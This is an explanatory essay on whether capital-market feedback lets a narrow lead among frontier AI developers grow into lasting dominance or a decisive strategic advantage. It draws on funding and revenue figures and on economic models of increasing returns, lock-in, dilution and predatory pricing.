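# Does capital market feedback turn narrow AI leads into decisive strategic advantages?

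## The claim that a small AI lead finances itself

In a capital feedback loop, a company's lead over its competitors brings in money, which the company uses to extend the lead. In artificial intelligence, the idea applies to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A developer slightly ahead of its rivals may earn more from customers and attract more from investors. It can then buy more computing power and hire more researchers to build a better next model. Researchers disagree about whether this keeps a company in front for a few years, lets it dominate a market, or gives it power that nobody else can check. A narrow lead here means a small margin over the next-best developer, usually counted in months. The term is unrelated to "narrow AI", which means a system built for one special purpose.

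Anthropic made a bold version of the claim in 2023, when it was two years old. In an investor pitch deck that TechCrunch obtained and reported on that April, Anthropic wrote that the companies that train the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Fast Company Middle East identifies the deck as part of Anthropic's Series C funding round. VentureBeat's *As Anthropic seeks billions to take on OpenAI, industrial capture is nigh* reports that the company hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries.

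The sentence in the deck is imprecise. It refers to "companies", so it allows for a small group that stays ahead together. "Anyone" might mean only new entrants, or it might include the leader's closest rival, which would be a much stronger prediction. The sentence was also an unusual sales pitch, because investors who believed it would supply money that could help make it true. Anthropic was not alone in this view. VentureBeat quotes an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote that the first company with a product in a new technology "is the long-term winner just because they got started first". The same article also gives evidence against this view, reporting that university groups had just built cheap chatbots, including Stanford's Alpaca, on top of a model from Meta. OpenAI, which had started first, was "playing catch-up" to Anthropic by May 2026, according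 to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### The five links

Developers now describe the loop openly as their business model. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, wrote of a "flywheel" in which computing power improves models, better models win users, users bring revenue, and revenue pays for more computing power. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) repeats the idea and adds investment to it. Taken apart, the loop has five links:

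1. From lead to revenue: more customers choose the better model, or they pay more for it.
2. From lead to investment: investors expect the leader to earn more in future and give it money now, on better terms than a rival would get.
3. From money to computing power and staff.
4. From computing power and staff to capability, meaning what the next model can do.
5. From capability to a longer lead, which requires the leader to improve faster than its followers do over the same period.

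Friar supports the account with OpenAI's growth. The company's computing power, measured by the electricity its machines draw, rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. Annualised revenue (what a year's sales would come to at the current pace) rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Both grew roughly tenfold. This fits the flywheel, but the same pattern would appear if investors had paid for the computing power in advance and customers had then taken up the capacity. The figures also don't test the last link in the account, because they don't compare OpenAI with a rival. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an analysis of the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public. The flywheel can turn at several companies at once, in which case the whole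 industry grows and the gaps between companies need not change.

People often use the same name for two other feedback loops. In one, AI systems do a growing part of AI research, so a better model speeds up work on its successor even if it brings in no new money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this kind of "closing the loop" as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and notes Anthropic's statement that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In the other, wide use of a model generates data and experience that improve it. Either loop could strengthen the capital loop, but evidence for either one doesn't show that money widens the lead.

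### What a frontier developer sells and what it costs

Developers train a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through a program on thousands of specialised chips and adjusting the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. Serving the model means running the finished program to answer customers. Both need the same sort of chips, but a training run costs the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion do, while the cost of serving rises with every request.

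Individuals and offices buy subscriptions, while software companies connect their own programs to the model and pay by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80 percent, to $0.20 for every million tokens a customer sent and $1.20 for every million the model wrote. OpenAI also earns money from advertising and shopping. Anthropic relies much more on business customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.28 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 came from enterprises that pay by usage.

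Over the same six months, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. If revenue turns into capability, it does so through this second kind of spending. By the company's own measure, which Tully cites, its revenue per dollar of computing costs rose from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 to just over two dollars by the second quarter of 2026.

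Developers have to reserve computing power on this scale years ahead, mostly from cloud providers, which own large data centres and rent them out. Kahn puts Anthropic's commitments for future cloud computing at $475 billion or more, and at up to $750 billion with leases for chips. Anthropic must pay much of this whether or not it uses the capacity, but many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The feedback loop can therefore also work in reverse. A developer that loses its lead may lose revenue quickly while its bills stay the same, which leaves it less to spend on catching up.

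### Equity, debt and valuation

A company that spends more than it earns needs outside money. Investors who buy equity own part of the company. The company doesn't have to repay them, and they profit if it becomes more valuable. Debt is a loan, which the company has to repay with interest even in a bad year. Convertible notes begin as debt and can turn into shares. A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. It reflects what the latest buyers expect of the company and is not money the company can spend.

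Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 illustrates the difference between a company's valuation and the cash it raises. The offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, which valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). The shares opened the next day at $111.50, putting Anthropic on track for a $2 trillion valuation (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026), and closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Anthropic's valuation rose and fell by hundreds of billions of dollars within a day, but the company received no cash from those changes.

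Valuation still matters to the loop because it determines how much ownership a company must give up for each dollar it raises. According to Fast Company Middle East, Anthropic raised $300 million in March 2023 at a valuation of $4.6 billion, so it sold about 6.5 percent of itself. Its 2026 offering raised about 270 times as much for a slightly smaller stake. The founders also kept control through a special class of shares, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on most stockholder matters and no claim on the profits. These figures don't show how much of the rise in Anthropic's valuation came from its lead and how much came from general enthusiasm for AI, and OpenAI raised $122 billion in the spring of 2026 while it was, by the account above, behind.

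In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received far more cash from investors than from its own business. The business produced about $3.45 billion in free cash flow, the money left over after running costs and equipment. A single funding round in May raised $65 billion, Tully reports, or nearly 19 times as much. By then revenue covered Anthropic's current research, and the investment added to its reserve for future spending. OpenAI needed outside money even for its running costs. Its 2025 accounts, which the writer Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to the newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, which is also an OpenAI investor.

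A company can report a large loss even when its operations are profitable. Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, nearly all of it because its convertible notes rose in value along with the company. Excluding that and some other non-cash items, it made an operating profit of $1.62 billion.

### Leaks, and the condition for a widening gap

A lead also erodes. Leaders publish research, employees change jobs, rivals study released products and copy what works, and sometimes someone steals the secrets. Economists call this spread of knowledge diffusion. Fast followers are best placed to profit from it, because they copy or improve on what the leader has shown to work and avoid paying for the dead ends. The usual example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that appeared to match the leading American models at a fraction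 of the cost, although US export controls limited its access to chips. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a short essay by the economist Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND, concludes from this case that such efficiency closes a gap in capability but does not by itself close a gap in data centres or in how widely businesses use the technology.

Whether a lead grows therefore depends on two rates. Let *G* be the lead in months. Suppose that over a year each month of lead brings in enough extra money, computing power and research to add *s* further months, and that diffusion removes *d* months. Then

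*G* next year = (1 + *s* − *d*) × *G* this year.

If *s* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.5, a six-month lead shrinks to two months after five years, even though each turn of the loop helps the leader. If the two values are swapped, the lead grows to about fifteen months. In this simple version, whether a lead grows depends only on whether *s* is larger than *d*, so a three-week lead can grow and a two-year lead can shrink.

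The five links together make up *s*:

*s* = (*r* + *v*) × *c* × *k* × *m*,

where *r* is the extra revenue that a month of lead brings in over a year and *v* the extra investment, *c* the computing power and staff that a dollar buys, *k* the capability that these add, and *m* the months of lead that the added capability is worth. Revenue and investment add up, since both are money, and a developer can make up for weak sales with eager investors. The remaining terms multiply, so one poor link spoils the rest. If chips have sold out, *c* falls towards zero for any extra dollar, and the leader's fortune buys it nothing that year. If ten times the computing power yields only a slightly better model, *k* does the damage.

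The real links will vary in strength, although these letters treat them as constant. As the gap widens, a follower may find copying harder, or easier because there is more to copy. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), the full RAND report behind the essay, builds a larger model on the same opposition between forces that amplify a lead and forces that erode it. Its leader and follower are whole economies, though, and a company within one faces different limits.

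### Three meanings of winning

Even if the gap widens, it could lead to very different outcomes, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The mildest outcome is a lasting lead, in which one developer stays ahead of the next-best through several generations of models while its rivals remain in business and not far behind. Evidence for this outcome would be the same company ranking first in each generation, together with a steady or growing clock-time lead, which is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. Frequent changes at the top or a shrinking clock-time lead would be evidence against it. The lead is hard to measure because developers hold back some of their strongest models, and a company may lead in programming while trailing in another area.

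Market dominance is a commercial position in which a company takes so much of the industry's revenue that it can set prices and terms, and its challengers can no longer finance a serious attempt to displace it. Having the best model does not guarantee this position, and a company can hold it with a weaker model if customers find it hard to leave. The signs of dominance would be a rising share of sales, prices that stay well above costs, and rivals that close or give up on frontier models because they cannot raise money. Steep price cuts, customers who switch freely, and large funding rounds for the runner-up would be evidence against it.

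The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" for a superiority great enough to allow complete world domination, so that no coalition of rivals or states could stop whoever held it. Sytsma places a decisive economic advantage between this and ordinary dominance, in which economic feedback keeps widening the gap until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance. Sytsma defines even that as a capacity for dominance that rests on resources, and the model behind it tracks income but not armies or alliances. A record valuation or a huge market share is therefore weak evidence for a decisive strategic advantage. Stronger evidence would be a company or state able to defeat or disable the defences of all the others, or to cut them off from computing power without their being able to respond. Dependence on others is evidence against it. Anthropic, for example, has promised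 much of its future spending on computing to Alphabet and SpaceX, which both build competing models.

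## How increasing returns can lock in an early leader

In the simple formula above, a lead grows or shrinks at the same rate whatever its size, and luck plays no part. In economists' models of increasing returns, by contrast, each further unit of output, use or investment makes the next one more rewarding. Chance can then create a self-reinforcing lead, and the size of the lead can decide whether it lasts. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, a profile of the economist, traces the idea to Alfred Marshall, who speculated in 1890 that a market of companies with increasing returns would go to whichever one first got a good start. Marshall could not say which company that would be. In the 1980s, Arthur added the chance events to the model and followed them step by step.

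### Arthur's two technologies

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes two new technologies, A and B, that compete to replace an old one. The model became widely known through a 1989 journal article. Adopters arrive one at a time, choose whichever technology gives them the higher return at that moment, and keep it. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. Each technology improves with use, so both types also gain from every earlier adopter of the one they choose.

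Suppose *x* people have adopted A and *y* have adopted B. Let *b* be the basic payoff from either technology, *h* the value of getting the one you prefer, and *g* the gain from each earlier adopter. (Arthur lets these values differ between the two types.) The payoffs are then:

| | Choosing A | Choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | *b* + *h* + *gx* | *b* + *gy* |
| S-type | *b* + *gx* | *b* + *h* + *gy* |

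An S-type gives up B when *gx* is greater than *h* + *gy*, that is, when A's lead, *x* − *y*, exceeds *h*/*g*. By the same reasoning, an R-type gives up A when B's lead exceeds *h*/*g*. If the preference (*h*) is worth 10 and each adopter adds 0.5 (*g*), the threshold is 20. With 30 adopters of A and 12 of B, an S-type would get 15 from A and 16 from B (leaving out *b*), so it still picks B. With 33 and 12, it would get 16.5 from A and 16 from B, so it picks A. From then on, new adopters of both types choose A, and its lead keeps growing.

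Before that point, the lead rises by one when an R-type arrives and falls by one when an S-type does. To an observer who doesn't know the order of arrival, the lead is a random walk, equally likely to rise or fall at each step. It is certain to reach 21 in one direction or the other eventually, and with these numbers that takes 441 adopters on average. If each adopter added only 0.1, the threshold would be 100, and reaching a decision would take about 10,200 adopters on average.

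A small lead makes a technology more likely to win the market but does not guarantee it. A technology that is 5 adopters ahead has a 62 percent chance of winning, and one that is 15 ahead has an 86 percent chance. The outcome is fixed only when the lead exceeds 20 adopters.

Arthur concludes from this that an observer can predict that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one. Early accidents don't average out the way they would if returns were constant or falling. The winner may also be the worse technology. If everyone gets a payoff of 10 from A plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and 8 from B plus 0.5 for each, the first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. The 101st adopter gets 20, but would have got 58 if everyone had chosen B. The subsidy needed to rescue the losing technology also grows with time. In the earlier example, a subsidy of just over 0.5 would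 bring S-types back to B when A is 21 ahead, but at a lead of 100 it would have to exceed 40.

Arthur uses the car engine as his historical example. He writes that petrol cars gained their edge over steam cars in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars available. Larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol cars and built them in quantity. Arthur thinks steam might have turned out better than petrol with the same development, although he warns against trusting engineering claims of this kind.

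Arthur's model leaves out much that matters for companies. Its adopters can't wait to see who wins, and they don't look ahead. Nobody owns the technologies, so nobody can cut prices to win early customers. Arthur also notes that both technologies can survive if the gains from adoption level off. When adopters do look ahead, he expects lock-in to become more likely in most cases, because a belief about who will win can be self-fulfilling even if it has little basis. Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors appealed to such a belief.

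Because the technologies in Arthur's model have no owners, an industry can get locked in to a technology without necessarily getting locked in to a company. Google researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and the whole industry adopted it. OpenAI still caught Google off guard by turning that design into a popular product.

### How strong the feedback must be

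A second model shows how the outcome depends on the strength of the feedback. In this model, an urn holds balls of two colours, one for each competitor, and each new ball stands for a new customer. The chance that the next ball has a given colour depends on that colour's share so far. Arthur developed a general version with the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski. According to *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), a review of the subject, two other groups had independently found the same model by 1980.

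In a common version, the chance is proportional to the share raised to a power *p*. With a 60/40 split and *p* = 2, the leader's chance is 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or about 69 percent.

| Power *p* | Leader's chance of the next customer at 60/40 | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | The lead keeps changing hands |
| 1 | 60% | Shares settle at a level that early luck decides |
| 2 | 69% | One side gets every new customer from some point on |

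*Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* (Oliveira, 2018) explains that one side ends with a monopoly when the feedback exponent is above 1. Between ½ and 1, the shares drift towards equality, but one side eventually takes a lead that it never loses. At ½ or below, no lead is permanent. In the previous section's terms, feedback can be strong enough for a lasting lead but too weak for market dominance.

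A lead can also last a long time without being permanent. If *p* is ¼, the time until the trailing side first overtakes grows with the cube of the initial number of balls, so doubling the number of early customers makes the wait eight times as long. If *p* is exactly ½, the wait grows exponentially. Several years of one firm leading are therefore poor evidence that a market is heading for monopoly.

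When the feedback exponent *p* is above 1, monopoly is certain but may take a long time to emerge. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) proves that once the urn holds many balls, a side with 52 percent will very probably never fall back to 51. Reaching such a lead is the slow part. The chance that the eventual loser collects more than *n* balls shrinks in proportion to *n* to the power 1 − *p*. With *p* = 2, a tenfold larger *n* makes this ten times less likely, but with *p* = 1.1, it reduces the chance by only about a fifth. A market with feedback only slightly stronger than proportional can therefore look competitive for a very long time and still end in monopoly.

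In the urn model, balls never leave the urn, and in Arthur's model, adopters never change their minds. Customers of AI companies do switch providers, so how far either model applies depends on what keeps them with the one they have.

### Sources of increasing returns in AI

*Concentrating Intelligence*, by the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024), compares AI developers with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, until one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. The paper attributes this to economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback and user inertia. Some of these forces carry over to frontier models much better than others.

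Fixed costs are the source of increasing returns that applies best to AI, because a developer can spread the cost of training over all its sales. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and a finding that such spending had roughly tripled each year. One training run can serve many markets, since the same model can edit text, plan holidays and find errors in programs. According to Anthropic's accounts, its computing for research and future models took about 60 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. A rival with half the revenue would have had to spend about 120 percent of its revenue to match that. But the advantage goes to the company with the most sales, which may not have the best model, and a rival with generous investors can cover the difference for years.

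Learning curves are a second source of increasing returns. Producers get better or cheaper as they gain experience, and economists have measured this effect closely in chipmaking. AI developers learn too. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent and more than tripled the model's speed less than 20 months after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. But learning favours the leader only while it stays inside the company, and entrants often pay a premium to recruit the leaders' employees. A lead can help a company keep its researchers, though, because they like to work where they have the most computing power and the best colleagues.

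Network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as others join, are weak in AI. The encyclopedia entry *path dependence* gives the example of railways, which benefit when more connecting lines share their track width. Korinek and Vipra see no comparable gain for someone using ChatGPT when a neighbour signs up. An indirect effect could develop if outside companies build their products for one model. Within a year of November 2023, users had made more than a hundred thousand custom versions of ChatGPT. But a software company that can connect to several models at once has less reason to choose the one others use.

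User data is a more doubtful source of increasing returns, and Korinek and Vipra don't regard it as the main source of improvement in models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the company that is behind if extra data quickly becomes less useful, because the leader's millionth conversation then adds less than the follower's thousandth. Developers can also generate artificial training data by running their own models, which makes having many customers less of an advantage and having money for computing power more of one.

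The two main groups of customers are subscribers and businesses that pay by the token, and subscribers are less likely to switch developers. A monthly fee discourages people from subscribing to several services at once, and habit keeps them with the one they have. Korinek and Vipra believe that user inertia makes a dominant position much more stable. Businesses that pay by the token can send their next request to another developer, and common technical standards make this easier. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from such businesses, so it is more exposed to a better rival than a company that relies on subscriptions.

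The market's history so far suggests that only modest forces keep customers from switching. In September 2023, GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. At the end of that year, ChatGPT had 39 percent of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft's products, which used the same OpenAI models, had another 30 percent. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, and in blind comparisons users preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55 percent of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra conclude that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough.

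More recent figures support the same conclusion. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. In August 2026 the use of frontier models scored about 1,150, roughly the score for nine equal companies and well below the 1,800 at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's technology alone would have contributed more than 4,700 points, counting its own and Microsoft's sales together. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier shares measure spending and the later ones usage, and a company with a modest share of usage may take a large share of the profit. Still, a fall of this size is hard to reconcile with an early lock-in by OpenAI. Akimitsu finds far more concentration among the industry's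 suppliers. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

OpenAI also held its large early share when the market was very small. Spending on generative AI was about $3 billion in 2023, less than a fifth of what Anthropic alone earned in the first half of 2026. In the urn model, OpenAI led when the urn held very few balls. A lead in the much larger market of 2026 might be harder to reverse. The digital platform markets also went through years of fierce competition before they tipped.

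Korinek and Vipra also describe a kind of increasing returns that the platforms lacked, the loop described earlier in which better models speed up AI research. They think this could let a leader pull steadily away, unless further progress gets harder too quickly.

### Why a growing market may still have few companies

A larger market can pay for more training runs, but growth often doesn't make room for more competitors. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains why. A sunk cost is money a company can't recover if it leaves the market. Some sunk costs are exogenous, meaning that technology fixes them, like the price of the smallest workable factory. Others are endogenous, meaning that companies choose how much to spend, as they do on research or advertising to make their products more attractive than their competitors'.

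Suppose companies keep 60 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of serving customers, and a competitive model costs $1.5 billion. A market with $10 billion in sales leaves $6 billion to pay for models, enough for four companies. If the market grows to $100 billion and the cost of a model stays the same, it can support 40 companies. But in a market ten times as large, a given improvement in quality can win ten times as many sales, so each company has reason to spend more on it. If this competition raises the cost of a competitive model to $15 billion, the larger market again supports only four companies.

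Sutton's argument depends on customers responding strongly to quality. If many of them are happy with a cheaper and weaker model, small developers can survive without matching the leaders' spending. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, serve such customers. Meta entered the market this way in February 2023, releasing Llama at no charge when it couldn't yet match the best models.

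Korinek and Vipra describe a similar pressure in AI. As the cost of a frontier model rises, a market of a given size supports fewer developers. The market is also growing, and they don't know whether it will grow faster than costs. They think the pressure helps explain why several start-ups gave up their independence in 2024. That March, Microsoft hired Inflection AI's founders and most of its staff and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai, respectively.

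Sutton's mechanism implies a minimum level of market concentration, but it doesn't determine which company leads. Four companies could trade first place with every generation of models while their combined spending keeps everyone else out. The mechanism therefore explains a small group staying ahead together better than it explains a single permanent leader. The wording of Anthropic's pitch allowed for such a group. Whether a leading company has reason to outspend the one behind it is a separate question about strategic investment.

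### QWERTY and the dispute over lock-in

The best-known example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) describes how Christopher Sholes spent six years from 1867 rearranging the keys of his machine to stop its metal typebars from jamming. Remington took over production in 1873 and finished the layout, placing all the letters of "TYPE WRITER" in the top row so that a salesman could type the name quickly. In the early 1880s there were little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rivals soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam. Some of these had a more sensible layout, with enough letters in the main row to spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by about 1905 the main makers of typewriters without typebars also offered QWERTY.

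David attributes QWERTY's dominance to the arrival of touch typing in the late 1880s, which typists learned on Remington's keyboard. Offices had more reason to buy a typewriter if many typists knew its layout, and typists had more reason to learn a layout that many offices used. Each choice of QWERTY therefore made the next more likely. Retraining a typist was costly, while manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they adopted the layout typists already knew. David considers the result a mistake. August Dvorak patented a different layout in 1932, and David reports that in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Private employers had little reason to pay for the training because a typist could take the skill to another job.

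The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, replied in 1995 that such stories run together three different claims. All three involve path dependence, in which an outcome depends on the order of early events. They illustrate them with the contest between the VHS and Beta formats for home video, which VHS won:

- First-degree path dependence means that an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. The two formats might have been equally good, with chance deciding between them.
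- In the second degree, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. Beta might later have proved superior.
- Third-degree path dependence requires an avoidable error. People knew of a better option, or know of one now that is worth the cost of switching, and a workable way to reach it existed, yet they stayed with the worse one.

Only third-degree path dependence shows that the market has failed, and Liebowitz and Margolis consider it rare. People who lose from a bad standard have a reason to look for a way out, and if every way out would cost more than it gained, staying is not a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis treat the ten-day figure as a third-degree claim, and say that their own 1990 study found the QWERTY case "highly problematic". Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and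 concludes that QWERTY and its European variants were highly efficient solutions to the technical problems and users' needs of their time.

This criticism weakens QWERTY as evidence that markets get stuck with bad products, but it does much less to weaken the idea that an early lead can last. A developer could stay in first place for a decade with the best model on the market, and its rivals would be just as locked out as if the model were inferior. First-degree path dependence is enough to produce this outcome, and Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this kind of path dependence is common.

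The Santa Fe Institute's profile of Arthur cites Facebook's victory over Myspace and Google's over Yahoo and AltaVista as cases of a company that got ahead and then locked in its market. But Facebook and Google both entered after the companies they beat, so increasing returns had not protected the earlier leaders, though they may have protected Facebook and Google once they were ahead.

Liebowitz and Margolis's argument also bears on investors. Nobody owned the QWERTY layout or could profit from replacing it, and the same is true of the technologies in Arthur's model. But a follower that owns a frontier model can sell it at a loss to win customers from the leader, as long as someone covers the loss. Investors have a reason to do so if they believe the follower has the better product. Capital markets can therefore fund a challenge to the leader as well as help it extend its lead.

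## How a lead makes capital easier to raise

In a perfect capital market, a high valuation would give a company no edge over its rivals. The economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller described such a market in 1958. Investors know what every company's plans are worth, selling shares costs nothing, and neither taxes nor the risk of bankruptcy distorts anyone's choices. A company's worth then doesn't depend on how it raises money, and leaders and followers alike can fund every project that is worth more than it costs.

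A leader might still raise more in this market because it has better projects. For example, it can justify a bigger model if it has more customers to spread the cost over. In that case, the advantage comes from the customers, and the extra capital is a result of it. A high valuation can widen a lead by itself only if investors misjudge one of the companies or some friction keeps the follower from funding projects that would pay off.

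### When dilution matters

When a company sells new shares, its existing owners are left with a smaller fraction of it, which is called dilution. If a leader worth $1,000 billion raises $50 billion, it is worth $1,050 billion afterwards, so the new investors own 50/1,050 of it, or 4.8 percent. A follower worth $100 billion that raises the same sum gives up 50/150, or 33 percent, so it seems to pay seven times as much for the same money.

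If investors price both companies correctly, it doesn't. Suppose the $50 billion pays for a project that would add $60 billion to the value of either company. The table compares a correct price with one at which investors pay only three quarters of what the shares are really worth. (At the correct price, the percentages are slightly lower than 4.8 and 33 because the price already includes the profit on the project.)

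| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Value without the project | $1,000 billion | $100 billion |
| Share sold at the correct price | 4.7% | 31.3% |
| What the old owners then have | $1,010 billion | $110 billion |
| Share sold at three quarters of the correct price | 6.3% | 41.7% |
| What the old owners then have | $993 billion | $93 billion |

At the correct price, both groups of owners gain $10 billion, which is the whole profit on the project. The follower's owners keep a much smaller percentage, but of a company that has grown by more than half. At the low price, both groups give up shares worth $67 billion for $50 billion in cash. The project's $10 billion profit offsets only part of that $17 billion gap, so they lose about $7 billion. The size of the company doesn't affect either result. The result depends on whether the price is wrong and whether the company has to sell shares at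 that price.

A lead can help with the second condition. A leader that earns enough from its customers can pay for the project itself, even if its share price is low. A follower without cash has to either sell shares at a loss or give up a project worth $10 billion, unless it can borrow. If it could borrow half the money on fair terms, it would lose only about $8 billion on the shares it sold, and the project would become worth doing.

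Dilution also matters when owners care about control. After three rounds of fundraising at the valuations in the first example, the leader's original owners would still hold 86 percent of their company, while the follower's would hold only 30 percent of theirs. Founders who want to stay in charge may stop raising money before they run out of good projects. Special voting shares, such as those at Anthropic, weaken this limit on fundraising.

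### Low prices do more than high ones

*When Does the Market Matter?* (Baker, Stein and Wurgler, 2003) models this reasoning formally. It calls a company equity-dependent if its cash and borrowing capacity can't cover all its worthwhile projects. Such a company may invest less than it should when the market undervalues it. An overvalued company in the model sells as many shares as it can but still invests only the efficient amount. A project that costs $50 billion and returns $45 billion loses $5 billion however cheaply the company raised the money, so the company does better to leave the money in the bank.

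This makes a leader's high valuation less useful than it looks. On this account, competition suffers mainly when the follower's share price is too low. Baker and colleagues mention one exception, where investors may not let an overvalued company leave the money it raises unspent, so it has to do something visible, such as buying another company. Investors who bought shares in an AI developer to pay for data centres might also insist that it spend the money.

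The evidence for the model comes from 52,101 yearly observations of American listed companies between 1980 and 1999. Baker and colleagues ranked the companies by an index of equity dependence, which rises with debt and falls with cash flow, dividends and cash reserves. They compared each company's capital spending with its Q, roughly its market value divided by the accounting value of its assets. When Q rose by one point, capital spending rose by 1.2 percent of assets in the least dependent fifth of companies and by 3.3 percent in the most dependent fifth. The average company's capital spending was about 8 percent of its assets a year.

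A high Q can simply mean that a company has good prospects and ought to invest more. Baker and colleagues therefore also looked at share returns over the next three years, since overpriced shares should do badly later. High investment tended to be followed by poor returns, especially in equity-dependent companies. But the main result is in dispute. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, a 2012 survey by Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, reports that Bakke and Whited (2010) corrected for errors in measuring Q and found that the link with financial constraints disappeared.

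If the model is right, frontier developers should be sensitive to share prices, because they are young and their plans require far more cash than they have. OpenAI, which has needed outside money even for its running costs, fits this description better than Anthropic. A general fall in AI share prices would then hurt OpenAI more, even if the quality of both companies' AI models stayed the same.

### The long purse

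A rich company can also use its money to attack a poorer rival by cutting prices below cost. Both companies lose money, and the rival runs out of money first. The economist Lester Telser analysed this "long purse" strategy in 1966. But if lenders know that the rival is sound and that the price war will end, they will lend it enough to hold out. The rich company can foresee this, so it never starts the war.

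Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, explain why lenders might not step in. Investors find it hard to judge whether managers are doing their jobs well, so they threaten to stop funding a company that performs badly. This threat keeps managers honest, but it also gives rivals a reason to make the company perform badly.

Suppose a price war would cost the leader $2 billion and raise the follower's chance of a bad year from 30 to 80 percent. Suppose also that investors always cut off the follower after a bad year, and that the leader gains $5 billion if the follower leaves the market. The war then brings the leader an average of $2.5 billion before its cost, so it is worth starting. If investors had agreed to renew the follower's funding after half of all bad years, the average would fall to $1.25 billion and the war would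 lose money. But the follower's managers would also have less to fear from a bad year they caused themselves. The best contract in Bolton and Scharfstein's model balances the risk that a rival causes a bad year against the risk that the managers do.

The theory suggests that a follower with patient investors is much harder to drive out than its losses indicate. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a company is cutting prices to drive out rivals. OpenAI's price cut on GPT-5.6 Luna might have been meant to hurt rivals, but a developer whose serving costs had fallen would also cut prices. Prices below the cost of serving customers would be better evidence, although a company may also accept early losses to build a customer base.

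### Debt, cash and market share

Studies of other industries suggest that companies gain when their rivals are short of money. *Capital Structure and Product-Market Competition* (Chevalier, 1995) studied American supermarkets after a wave of leveraged buyouts in the late 1980s, in which investors bought chains largely with borrowed money that the chains then had to repay. When a chain announced a buyout, the market value of its local rivals rose. Other chains were also more likely to enter or expand in a local market where a large share of the existing chains had gone through buyouts.

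These rivals may have gained because chains with heavy debts competed less hard. Low prices are a kind of investment, because a shop gives up profit now to win customers who will come back. A heavily indebted chain needs the profit now, so it is less willing to keep prices low. Chevalier's results fit this explanation at least as well as they fit a price war.

*Capital Structure and Product Market Behavior* (1995), a study of factories, found a similar pattern in industries with few competitors. Companies that took on a lot of debt became more likely to close plants and less likely to invest. Their rivals invested more when the indebted companies had a larger share of the market.

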